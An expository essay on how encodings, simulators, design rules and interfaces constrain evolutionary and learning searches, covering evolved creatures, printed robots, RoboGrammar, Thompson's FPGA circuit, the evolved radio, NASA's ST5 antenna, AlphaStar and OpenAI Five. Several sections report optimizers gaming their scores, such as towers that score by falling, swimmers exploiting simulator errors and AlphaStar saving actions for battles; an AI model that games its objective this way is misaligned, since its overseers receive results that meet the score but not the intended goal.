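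Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. He then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, and some scores rose almost tenfold. The new winners had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air, so a longer pole earned a higher score.

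Restricting the search to bodies that can be built would still have allowed all these cheats. For example, a wooden pole with a heavy top can be built, and it falls over in reality much as it does in a simulation.

Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Sims's simulator advanced in small time steps, and its errors built up when something moved fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts rapidly and shot through the water on energy created by these errors. Some jumpers threw themselves into the air by knocking two corners of their own bodies together. Sims corrected the code.

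Nick Cheney and his collaborators evolved soft robots made of many small cells. Cheney (2014) points out in *Unshackling evolution* that rigid parts limit how a robot can move compared with an octopus arm or an elephant's trunk. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. As a result, the search shrank the bodies to a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator corrected the overlap by pushing them upward. If the ground pushes back like a spring, a cell that sinks ten times as deep comes out with a hundred times as much energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

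Cheney's team changed the simulator by increasing the damping at the ground and recalculating the time step, and changed the search space by raising the minimum body size. The larger minimum prevents the optimizer from exploiting any remaining simulator errors that affect tiny bodies, but it also excludes small robots that would have moved without exploiting errors. Lehman and colleagues do not separate the effects of the three changes, so it is unclear whether the new minimum was needed once the physics had improved.

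### LEGO bricks with a safety margin

In the late 1990s, Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University evolved LEGO structures. Each genotype was a tree, as in genetic programming. They let a candidate into the population only if it was structurally stable in their simulation.

The stability check depends on how much load a joint between two bricks can take. Funes's *Modeling and the Reality Gap* lists manufacture, age, dirt, temperature and humidity as reasons that real bricks vary. Funes and Pollack therefore modeled every joint as 20 per cent weaker than expected, a figure Funes says they set intuitively.

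The margin excludes some structures that would have stood. The strain on a joint grows with the load's weight and its distance from the joint. If an arm of negligible weight could hold a load 50 cm out, the model accepts that load only out to 40 cm. In return, the margin covers every cause of weak joints, including causes that nobody measured. It would not help if the model left out a way for the structure to fail.

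For one project, the researchers designed a rotating crane base themselves and gave it to the search as a set of constraints. The search found an arm to lift half a kilogram, the computer printed a building plan, and a person assembled the bricks. A video accompanying Brandeis University's *Computer Evolution of Buildable Objects* shows the crane lifting a half-kilogram roll of solder, the only load the search had aimed for. This does not show how much more the arm could have carried, or how often other evolved structures collapsed.

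A LEGO table was harder to evolve. In *Evolving three-dimensional Lego structures*, Funes (2001) wanted a table ten bricks high that could hold 50 grams anywhere on its top. A candidate earned 1 to 2 points while it was growing to the right height, 2 to 3 while it was covering the required surface, then more for supporting the weight everywhere and finally for using few bricks.

The first runs never covered the table's whole surface. Funes's *Problems defining the fitness function* gives three likely reasons. Mutations tended to change the structure a lot, which made fine adjustment difficult. His LEGO set had no 1 × 1 bricks. The score also hardly distinguished good candidates from slightly better ones, since 2.0 is only about 5 per cent more than 1.9. Using the exponential of the score doubled that advantage to about 10 per cent, but the gaps remained. Funes then redefined success as covering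 96 per cent of the surface, which the bricks and mutations could achieve, and a run succeeded. This change is easy to justify because small gaps matter less in a table than they would in a boat.

### Robots from a printer

A person had to assemble the crane by hand. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, used a 3D printer for most of that work. Their robots consisted of plastic bars with ball-and-socket joints, motors that lengthened or shortened a bar, and artificial neurons that drove the motors. The robots had no sensors, so they could only repeat a pattern of movement.

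The genotype listed the position of each joint, the length and stiffness of each bar, the strength of each neural connection, and which neuron drove which bar. Mutations changed a length or a connection slightly, added or removed a loose part, split a bar in two, or attached a neuron to a bar. The search began with 200 empty robots and ran for 300 to 600 generations. Fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved in 12 cycles of its neural network. Several tens of generations usually passed before any robot moved, because a robot needs at least a neuron with a changing output and a bar attached to it to move.

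Lipson and Pollack also restricted how the robots could move. Their simulator treated the body as balanced and at rest in every frame, which allows crawling and slow walking but not jumping. They chose such motion because it transfers more reliably to real machines. Because the simulation has no momentum, a robot could not keep rolling after a fall. They gave the simulated bars the measured properties of the printing plastic and added random noise.

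A program automatically replaced each line of a winning design with a ready-made model of a bar, joint or motor mount. The printer produced the whole body in one piece, including the moving joints, in 12 to 22 hours, and a person snapped in the motors. The table compares the distances for the three robots built, adjusted for the smaller scale at which Lipson and Pollack printed them.

| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Real distance (cm) | Share achieved |
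|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% |

Of the three robots, the one that travelled least in simulation travelled furthest in reality. Lipson and Pollack attribute this to the other two robots' limbs slipping on the surface, and conclude that their friction model was unrealistic. They stress that all three moved by the mechanism that had evolved in simulation, and they describe the physical robots as faithful copies. That is fair as a description of the gaits, but the simulation failed to identify the fastest of the three. A search that ranks bodies by simulated distance favours those that gain most from the simulator's errors, and here the excess grip in simulation would have helped some bodies far more than others.

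Three robots are too few to establish the pattern, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites Evan Malone's similar assessment that the physical machines typically performed less impressively than their simulations, though in a qualitatively similar way. Every robot used only parts from the list, but this did not affect the friction error, which concerned the floor rather than the parts.

### A grammar for robot bodies

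A graph grammar works like the grammars for programs, except that each rule replaces one node of a network diagram with a small piece of network. *RoboGrammar*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, uses a graph grammar to produce diagrams of robots, in which each node stands for a part that someone could make or buy. The parts are body and limb links of 10 or 15 cm, wheels, connectors, and joints that stay rigid, roll, twist, or bend like a knee or an elbow. One group of rules lays out the body and limbs, and another chooses the part for each place. A body segment can carry at most one pair of legs, and the two legs must be identical. The simulator limits the torque of every joint to one newton-metre, which a cheap hobby motor can supply.

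The grammar describes hundreds of thousands of robots, but it does not guarantee that every one is physically possible. Some designs have parts that overlap in the starting pose, and the simulator discards these designs. In one search method, Zhao and colleagues drew a replacement for each discarded design instead of giving it a low score, because that would have steered the search towards simple robots, whose parts overlap less often.

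Zhao and colleagues tested robots on several kinds of terrain, including ridges, ice, gaps and walls. Their main search method trains a neural network to predict how good a half-finished robot could become. In 2,000 trials it found better robots than random search or a standard tree search found in 5,000. Random search still did fairly well, and after 20,000 designs it had found a varied set of robots that made different trade-offs between terrains. The researchers note that evolutionary methods use about as many trials on a single goal.

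All these results come from simulation. In MIT's *Computer-aided creativity in robot design*, Zhao calls the user's list of parts "key to making sure the final robots can actually be built". In their paper, Zhao and colleagues use buildable to mean only that someone could assemble the robot in its starting pose. They leave the match between simulated and physical motion to future work.

Some of these restrictions would still block earlier exploits. With no link shorter than 10 cm and a weak motor at each joint, a robot is less able to twitch a tiny part at great speed. But the score does more than the grammar to discourage falling. A robot that stands still, upright and facing forwards earns 4 points, and each metre per second of forward speed adds 2. A robot that falls forward onto its nose loses all 4 points for as long as it stays there, so it would need to average 2 metres per second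 to make up for them. Sims's towers, at half a metre per second, would have scored lower than a robot that stood still.

Modular robots suit automated design because they consist of identical or interchangeable units with fixed connectors. However, a robot simulated with standard parts may not be buildable. Zhao and colleagues mention a system by Deepak Pathak and others in which simple modules learn to join into a larger body, and object that real modules could not plausibly rearrange themselves in that way. *1D Printing of Recyclable Robots* (Risi, 2017) describes a system tested on hardware. It made three robots from the same source material, each for a different locomotion task, and could reuse the material of old robots in new ones.

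### Checking designs after the search

In 2020, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard designed tiny moving bodies made of frog skin and heart-muscle cells. They applied manufacturing limits after the search instead of building them into the encoding. An evolutionary algorithm searched among simulated bodies. One filter then removed designs whose movement broke down when the simulation added random noise, and another removed designs the team could not make with its methods. The researchers shaped the remaining designs from living tissue.

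A filter at this stage lets the designer measure how much the rule reduces performance. If the best simulated body travels 85 units and the best one that passes the filter travels 60, a better way of building could add up to 25 units. RoboGrammar cannot provide such a figure. The drawback of a late filter is that the search may be wasted on bodies that nobody can make. If one finalist in a hundred is buildable and the search returns fifty, the chance that none can be built is about 60 per cent.

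The noise and manufacturing filters also catch different faults. Adding noise to the simulation will reveal a body that only just balances, even if that body is easy to make, but it won't reveal an error that is the same in every trial. Lipson and Pollack had added noise to their simulation too, and their robots still slipped.

Testing real machines avoids the simulator's errors, such as those in friction. In 2015, Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida used a robot that assembled small moving machines, observed how they performed, and used the results to design the next ones. Physical trials make the search much shorter. The robot built 500 machines, whereas Lipson and Pollack's search had scored about 100,000 simulated robots. Physical trials also don't correct a badly chosen score, which could still reward a tower for falling over.

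### How far the parts decide the look

Lipson and Pollack wanted parts as elementary as possible because they reasoned that simpler parts carry fewer of the designer's assumptions. They argue that earlier searches, which used larger components and limited ways of joining them, reached acceptable results sooner but excluded part of the design space.

Their own robots moved in many different ways. One pushed against the floor with a central bar, another alternated its centre motor with two side motors, and a third dragged itself along with a motor that pressed down from a raised body. Others crawled on two limbs or moved sideways like crabs. The arrow was symmetrical although nothing in the code asked for symmetry, perhaps because a symmetrical robot tends to travel in a straight line and so covers more ground. Running the search on many processors at once biased it towards simple robots, which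 finished their trials sooner and so reproduced more often.

LEGO bricks are larger and more familiar than bars, but the structures evolved from them did not look like anything a person would build. Critics found this unsettling. In *Surprise in Design*, Funes was encouraged by it and attributed it to a search constrained by the laws of physics rather than by design rules.

RoboGrammar contains such rules, and its robots look more familiar. In an article republished by SpaceWar, Zhao said that most of the designs ended up with four legs and suggested that human designers may have been right to favour them. This evidence is hard to interpret because the grammar restricts the designs. It adds legs only in pairs, although a head or tail limb can add an odd one, and it allows no more than 40 rule applications per design.

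The simplest four-legged walker in the paper, with one joint in each leg, takes 23 applications. Adding a third body segment with a pair of legs takes 11 more, for 34 in total, and a fourth would bring the total to 45, which is over the limit. Adding a joint and link to both legs of a pair takes three more. A robot with four legs and three joints in each is therefore within the limit, at 35, but one with six legs and two joints in each is over it, at 43.

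The limit on rule applications probably mattered little on flat ground, where the best hundred designs from the main search used 25 on average. On ridges and gaps the best robots had long limbs, and a six-legged robot with equally long limbs would often have exceeded the limit. Zhao and colleagues varied the grammar on flat ground, in one test removing the long limb link and the elbow joint and in another letting opposite legs differ. The search still made steady progress, but it needed more trials to reach the same score with the more complex grammars. A limit of 60 would allow six legs with three joints each, which takes 52 applications, and would test whether four-legged robots still do better than six-legged ones.

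## Circuits and antennas evolved with and without design rules

Restricting a search to a kit of standard robot parts helps ensure that someone can assemble the result. Electronic engineers restrict their designs mainly so they can predict how a circuit will behave on any chip of the right type. In the 1990s, researchers began running evolutionary searches on real chips without these restrictions.

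### What the rules protect against

A digital circuit consists of logic gates, small groups of transistors that combine incoming voltages into an outgoing one. Engineers treat each voltage as either on or off, for example 5 volts or 0. A gate that receives 4.6 volts responds to it as on and outputs close to 5, so small disturbances disappear at each gate instead of accumulating.

Most digital circuits also have a clock, a signal that ticks at a steady rate, and store results only on a tick. Gates do not all switch at the same moment, so an output can flicker between right and wrong values before it settles. If the slowest path through the gates takes 40 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 50, the flickering stops before the circuit stores the output. A chip that is 6 per cent slower needs 42.4 nanoseconds, so it still gives the right answer.

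Chips of the same model do vary by about this much. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter loaded the same hand-designed ring of gates, with no clock, onto four chips of one model. The chips were field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The ring oscillated at 9.365 million cycles a second on the slowest chip and 9.912 million on the fastest.

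Engineers also divide a circuit into modules that affect one another only through a few specified connections. Thompson (1997) points out in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that without such constraints, a designer would have to solve equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at once.

Conservative design limits leave some of a chip's capability unused. Rowlings, Tyrrell and Trefzer (2021), in *Operating Beyond FPGA Tool Limitations*, ran a test circuit without errors at twice the maximum frequency the design software allowed, and at 50 °C above its maximum operating temperature.

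### Evolving a circuit on the chip itself

Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, dropped all these rules. He let evolution configure a 10 × 10 corner of an FPGA with 4,096 cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass signals through. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so the genotype was a direct encoding of 1,800 bits. No setting could damage the chip, so any string was a legal circuit and Thompson needed no penalties or repairs. The computer loaded every candidate onto the chip and measured its behaviour instead of simulating it.

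The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock that ticks a million times a second could count the ticks in each cycle, 1,000 for the slower tone and 100 for the faster one. But Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task impossible because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones' cycles are roughly 100,000 times as long.

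Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. Its score was the difference between its average output voltages during the two tones. An earlier score had failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for "on", so it did not reward the small improvements that evolution depends on. The new score at first gave a little credit to circuits that merely copied the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson adjusted two constants so that these circuits scored zero.

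The population of 50 evolved for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input but also made small, very fast oscillations just below the normal "on" voltage. Later waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, after which the output switched cleanly between 5 and 0 volts.

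### Cells that mattered without being connected

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held randomly chosen cells at a constant output and kept each one fixed if the circuit still performed as well. Only 32 cells had to remain active. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. One cell's output led nowhere, yet holding it constant severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, which are influences that modular design is meant to exclude.

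Thompson thought a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but he had no human design to compare it with and conceded that a brilliant engineer might prove him wrong. Freedom from design rules may not fully explain the circuit's small size. Fewer mutations can damage a circuit that depends on fewer cells, so its offspring are more likely to work.

The circuit was reliable only under the conditions in which it had evolved. At the usual chip temperature of about 31 °C it separated the tones by a wide margin, giving a steady 5 volts for anything above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 for anything below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each temperature, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C that the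 population had experienced. Its only measure of time was the behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

Thompson suspected that the circuit would also fail on another chip of the same model, but in this experiment he tested only a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent in the new region. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

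### Testing under more conditions

Thompson planned to make evolved circuits robust without restoring the design rules, by scoring every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, run at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would lose points on the others. The chips could run at the same time, so the search would take no longer. He pursued the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Paul Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Whitley and colleagues describe his apparatus, the "Evolvatron", as an artificial environment that subjected evolving circuits to a series of controlled pressures.

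This approach still allows compact unclocked circuits, but it protects only against the variations covered by the tests. A clock with a timing margin tolerates slow gates whatever the cause, whereas a circuit evolved across different temperatures, voltages and chips may still depend on some other condition. Thompson acknowledged that he could not test every combination of even the conditions he had listed.

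### The oscillator that became a radio

Layzell had already met several conditions that nobody would have listed. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe his attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, from ten transistors and without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The transistors plugged into a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. For any frequency f above 60 Hz, the score was

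a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, k a constant, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of twenty readings of the frequency, and f_target 25 kHz. A perfectly steady signal of 20 kHz would therefore earn 80 per cent of the available credit for frequency. Below 60 Hz only a counted, so that a circuit could not earn frequency credit by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the mains.

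Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks of the circuit board acting as the aerial. Layzell had guarded against mains hum but not radio, and the signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test for the circuits to score well.

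The radio circuits put out only 10 to 50 millivolts, while the true oscillators reached at least 100, so requiring a minimum signal strength would have rejected these particular circuits. But Layzell rewarded weak signals because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and his preliminary runs had confirmed that scoring oscillation alone gave the search nothing to start from.

The true oscillators had hidden dependencies too. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again once Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In an earlier experiment, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to 0 volts, and failed when Layzell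 disconnected it.

Bird and Layzell nevertheless consider the radio a rare kind of success, because evolution had built a sensor that no one had specified. They know of only one earlier device that developed its own sensor, an electrochemical one that Gordon Pask trained in 1958 to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. They argue that constraining the search would make circuits easier to understand but would prevent such discoveries. In their view, a simulation cannot practically produce them either, because its programmer has to specify in advance how the surroundings affect the sensor.

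Simulation is thus itself a strong restriction, because it excludes every influence the programmer did not model, such as radios and soldering irons. However, a search can exploit errors in the simulator instead, as the evolved robots did.

### Bent wires for three satellites

NASA's evolved antennas came from a simulated search with many more restrictions. The Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission needed antennas for three small satellites that would study Earth's magnetic surroundings. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the requirements. The antenna had to fit within 15.24 cm in height and diameter, weigh less than 165 grams, transmit at 8,470 MHz, receive at about 7,209 MHz, and reflect little of the signal back down the feed line. At all angles between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to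 be at least as strong as that of an antenna radiating equally in every direction (a gain of at least 0 decibels).

From past experience with wire antennas, Lohn and colleagues allowed only designs with four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The search evolved one arm and the computer copied it three times. They used two encodings for the arm:

- In the branching encoding, the genotype was a tree of commands such as "rotate 30 degrees about the vertical axis" or "add a wire 1 cm long and 0.032 cm in radius". Wherever the tree split, the wire split too.
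- In the non-branching encoding, the genotype was a list of coordinates for the points where the wire bends. An arm of four straight segments needed twelve numbers.

In the branching search, the program simulated each design several times with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. This guarded against manufacturing errors, which the evolved lens had tolerated badly. The resulting antennas also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies. The target gain was 0.5 decibels instead of 0, to leave room for simulation errors. To save time, the simulator treated the satellite as an infinite flat metal sheet. Lohn and colleagues then checked good designs on a surface of the real size and shape.

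Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from each search. With only one run's winner for each encoding, the experiment cannot show which encoding was better. They describe the branching antenna as fully compliant with the mission's requirements, but its reflections in the test chamber were slightly above the limit. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and expected to correct it.

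The mission's contractor, a laboratory at New Mexico State University, had meanwhile designed a conventional antenna of four wires wound into a helix. It did not strictly meet the original gain requirement, because the laboratory had aimed at an additional "desired" specification that favoured directions near the horizon, and the mission's managers accepted this. The two designs therefore had partly different goals. The evolved antenna had high gain over a wider range of angles and did not need the helix's two extra circuits. Designing and building its first prototype took an estimated three person-months, against five for the helix, but the evolved antenna was harder to make without automated wire-bending and soldering machines. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011), Hornby, Lohn and Linden state that both evolved antennas outperformed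 the contractor's.

A change to the satellites' orbit then changed the antenna requirements. According to Tech Briefs, a magazine that reports on NASA's inventions, the team mostly changed the fitness functions, and within a month it had evolved, built and tested two new antennas. NASA approved one for the mission, and it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The new orbit required little new work because most of the mission's details were in the fitness functions, and the encodings contained general knowledge about wire antennas that still applied.

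The evolved antenna looked organic, and Lohn and colleagues doubted that an expert would have designed it, even though the encoding limited the search to four identical arms built from a list of wire commands. Thompson's circuit was compact because it used whatever physical effects the silicon provided, but this also made it depend on temperature and position on the chip, which became apparent only when he varied them. The antenna search could use only effects included in the simulator, and its score already accounted for construction errors. The comparison is uneven, though, because a bent wire has far fewer properties that drift with temperature than a hundred connected cells.

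### Why unconstrained circuits remain rare

Research on unclocked FPGA evolution nearly stopped after Xilinx discontinued the chip Thompson had used. Xilinx had published what each of the chip's configuration bits did, but manufacturers of later chips kept this information secret or encrypted it. Whitley and colleagues consider this the main cause of the decline, while others have pointed to slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. The method became possible on an FPGA again after hobbyists and researchers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip.

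Whitley and colleagues used that chip to evolve an oscillator without a clock. A full description of its 96 cells would have taken 82,944 bits, far too many to search, so they allowed each cell only two inputs, links only to its eight neighbours and one logic function. These limits made the search manageable, but they did not protect the circuit from its surroundings as a clock does. The best oscillator reached its target frequency but sometimes drifted by as much as 100 Hz. On two other chips of the same model it produced no output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. When the original chip reached 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the chip needed several minutes to warm up before the circuit worked.

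Whitley and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that simulation dominates evolved circuit design, because manufacturers need a design that works on every copy of a chip. They still consider evolution on real chips promising and call it wasteful to ignore the quirks of individual devices. One project they cite, from 2006, kept the clocks and used a genetic algorithm to correct timing errors on the chips after manufacture. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes how a spacecraft's electronics would evolve new configurations during operation to cope with extreme heat or cold. A circuit that works on only one chip at one temperature is then acceptable if the search can run again when conditions change.

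## Limits on what game-playing agents can see and do

Designers of game-playing agents often slow their programs down, mainly to make a victory over a person meaningful. They do this through the interface, which consists of the observations (the data the agent receives about the game) and the action space (the moves it can make). Training can find only policies that respond to those observations with those moves, so the interface limits the search much as an encoding does.

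In a real-time game, a person has to watch a screen, react and press keys, while a program can read the positions of its pieces directly and issue thousands of commands a minute. Researchers would learn little about planning from a program that won by speed alone. Vinyals et al. (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that the makers of the strategy game StarCraft II designed it with human limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the nature of the game. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, writes that simple programs have for years controlled dozens of StarCraft soldiers individually, which no person can do, but still could not beat a highly skilled player.

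Other restrictions make a game easier to learn. A StarCraft agent can have about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and may make thousands of choices before it learns whether it has won. Removing some moves, or having the agent act less often, shortens the search. Restrictions added for fairness can make learning harder. If the agent has to move a camera around the map as a person does, a game takes two or three times as many steps.

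### AlphaStar's first matches

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races with different units. AlphaStar, a neural network from Google's DeepMind, first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing against many variants of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. The agents played only the Protoss race on a single map, and TLO normally competes with another race.

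AlphaStar received a list of all the units the game's rules allowed it to see anywhere on the map, whereas a human player sees one screenful at a time and has to move the camera to see the rest. AlphaStar could take at most 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute, and at most 300 in any full minute. On average, 350 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action.

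DeepMind's January 2019 announcement of these results, *AlphaStar*, gave the agent's average as 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that the agent had won through better decisions, not faster clicking, quicker reactions or its wider view. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than either player's.

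### When the fast actions came

Korzekwa examined the recordings to see what the players were doing when they acted fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa's fastest five-second burst was also faster, at a rate of 615 actions a minute to AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa's burst came early in the game, while he switched back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them orders. AlphaStar's burst came in the battle that probably decided the game, and was mostly precisely timed commands to individual units.

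Korzekwa measured bursts of actions in 15 games between human professionals. Outside combat, the players often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute, partly by holding down a key to repeat one command. In combat they usually peaked between 200 and 350, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar needed a burst of nearly 500 in each game it won against MaNa, and it made no inaccurate clicks. One human professional won a game without exceeding 215 in any combat burst he measured.

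Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, but that it was hard to tell how much of the victory it explained. He had to judge which actions belonged to combat, and he isn't an expert player. A harsher analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, summarised in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, puts the agent's rate above 1,000 actions a minute for five-second periods. That is well over the nominal cap, partly because the game's counter can count one of the agent's actions several times.

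AlphaStar's cap limited the total number of actions but let the agent choose when to take them. It seemed to save many of its allowed actions for the critical moments of a battle, when quick and precise control matters most. A limit on the average rate would not have prevented this, and a limit of 50 actions in five seconds still allowed more than people manage in combat.

Some people didn't think AlphaStar's speed was a problem. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, a review of contests between humans and programs, cite a view that AlphaStar's exploitation of its advantages was good, because DeepMind wanted methods for solving real problems. A former semi-professional player, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought the whole debate about clicking was misguided because skill at StarCraft is the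 ability to work out the right actions very fast, which makes speed part of playing well. That is a reasonable account of human skill, but it doesn't show that a person who had worked out AlphaStar's commands could have entered them in time.

### Tighter limits on the public ladder

DeepMind consulted professional players and the game's publisher, Blizzard, before testing AlphaStar against the public later in 2019. The new interface was stricter in every respect.

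| | Matches of December 2018 | Public games of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units on the whole map | Full detail only inside a movable camera frame, plus an overview map |
| Most actions in five seconds | 50 | 22 |
| Average wait between observations | 250 ms | 370 ms |
| Processing and network delay | About 100 ms | About 110 ms |
| Races and maps | Protoss, one map | All three races, four maps |

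DeepMind's October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that one action can combine a selection, an order and a target, so it can count as up to three actions on the game's own counter. The cap of 22 actions in five seconds could therefore register as 792 actions a minute. Moving the camera counts toward the cap, although the game doesn't count it as an action. The cap alone would still let the agent take all 22 actions within one second.

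AlphaStar played 30 games with each race, under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to take part. It won 25 games as Protoss and 18 each as Terran and Zerg. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, which placed it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the game's highest league. The same method gave the professional player TLO a rating of 6,334, close to AlphaStar's as Protoss. These were single games against strangers, and Vinyals and colleagues note that they do not directly measure whether a person who played the agent repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

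TLO judged that the new agent had excellent control but "doesn't feel superhuman". He advised the team and co-authored the paper, so his judgment is informed but not independent. MaNa found the games compelling under the new limits and could still spot weaknesses in the agent's play.

The published speeds support TLO up to a point. As Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions a minute, slightly more than its human opponents' 165, but it peaked at 587 while they peaked at 1,814. However, a person can reach such a peak by holding down a key, as Korzekwa found with rapid bursts in professional games. The fairest comparison would count only actions during combat, which the overall figures do not. In the public games he looked at, Korzekwa saw AlphaStar reach no more than 380 actions a minute, and that was outside combat, but he analysed these games less thoroughly than the December matches.

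### What the limits did to learning

Vinyals and colleagues also tested how the cap affected training. They trained agents under different caps for about 10 billion steps, playing Protoss against Protoss on one map, and rated them all against the same opponents.

| Cap, as a share of AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
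| No cap | 1,392 |

Halving the action allowance barely lowered the agent's rating, so under these conditions the agent did not depend on using the full allowance. Very tight caps lowered the rating a lot. Surprisingly, looser caps also lowered it, by 129 points when the team doubled the allowance and by 148 when it removed the cap. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have focused more on refining their control of individual units than on learning varied strategies.

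An agent without a cap can still play every policy that a capped agent can, so its best possible policy is at least as good. Its lower rating must therefore come from what training found in the time it had. Similarly, the repair system Prophet returned fewer correct patches from its largest search space, although that space contained more of them. The experiment does not show that speed is useless, because an agent trained for much longer without a cap might have overtaken the others.

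The camera view also weakened agents trained only to imitate people, which beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent in 96 per cent of games when they could see the whole map and 87 per cent when they had to use the camera. In January, DeepMind had reported that an agent trained further by reinforcement learning with the camera became almost as strong as one without it, at least on an internal leaderboard. MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in a live match that month. Korzekwa thinks the prototype probably lost because it handled the camera poorly and had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. But he could not rule out that the earlier agents had the same weaknesses and that MaNa needed a few games to find them.

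### OpenAI Five and the rules of the match

OpenAI restricted both the game and the agent when it built OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in the opposing base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, one for each hero on its team (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

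The game runs at 30 frames a second, and each network acted on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute game took about 20,000 decisions instead of 81,000. At each decision, a network chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. The developers gave it the game state as about 16,000 numbers rather than as screen images, because rendering every training game would have required many times more computing. Hand-written rules decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and controlled the courier, the unit that carries purchases from the base to the heroes. Berner and colleagues believed the agent could eventually do better without these rules, but it was still using them when it beat the world champions.

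OpenAI made only 17 of the game's 117 heroes available. Two opposing teams can be filled in about 4.9 million ways from 17 heroes without repeating a hero, compared with about 22 quadrillion ways from 117. The restriction made it much easier for training to cover the situations that might arise in a match. OpenAI also left out items that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the extra technical work.

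These restrictions differ from AlphaStar's cap, which made the agent's task harder. A small hero pool favours the agent, which has trained only with those heroes, over people who know the whole game, even though the limit applies to both teams. It also keeps human opponents from choosing heroes that the agent has never met. Canaan and colleagues cite a warning by AI researcher Mike Cook that the agent could lose to unusual line-ups or to tactics it had not met when practising against itself.

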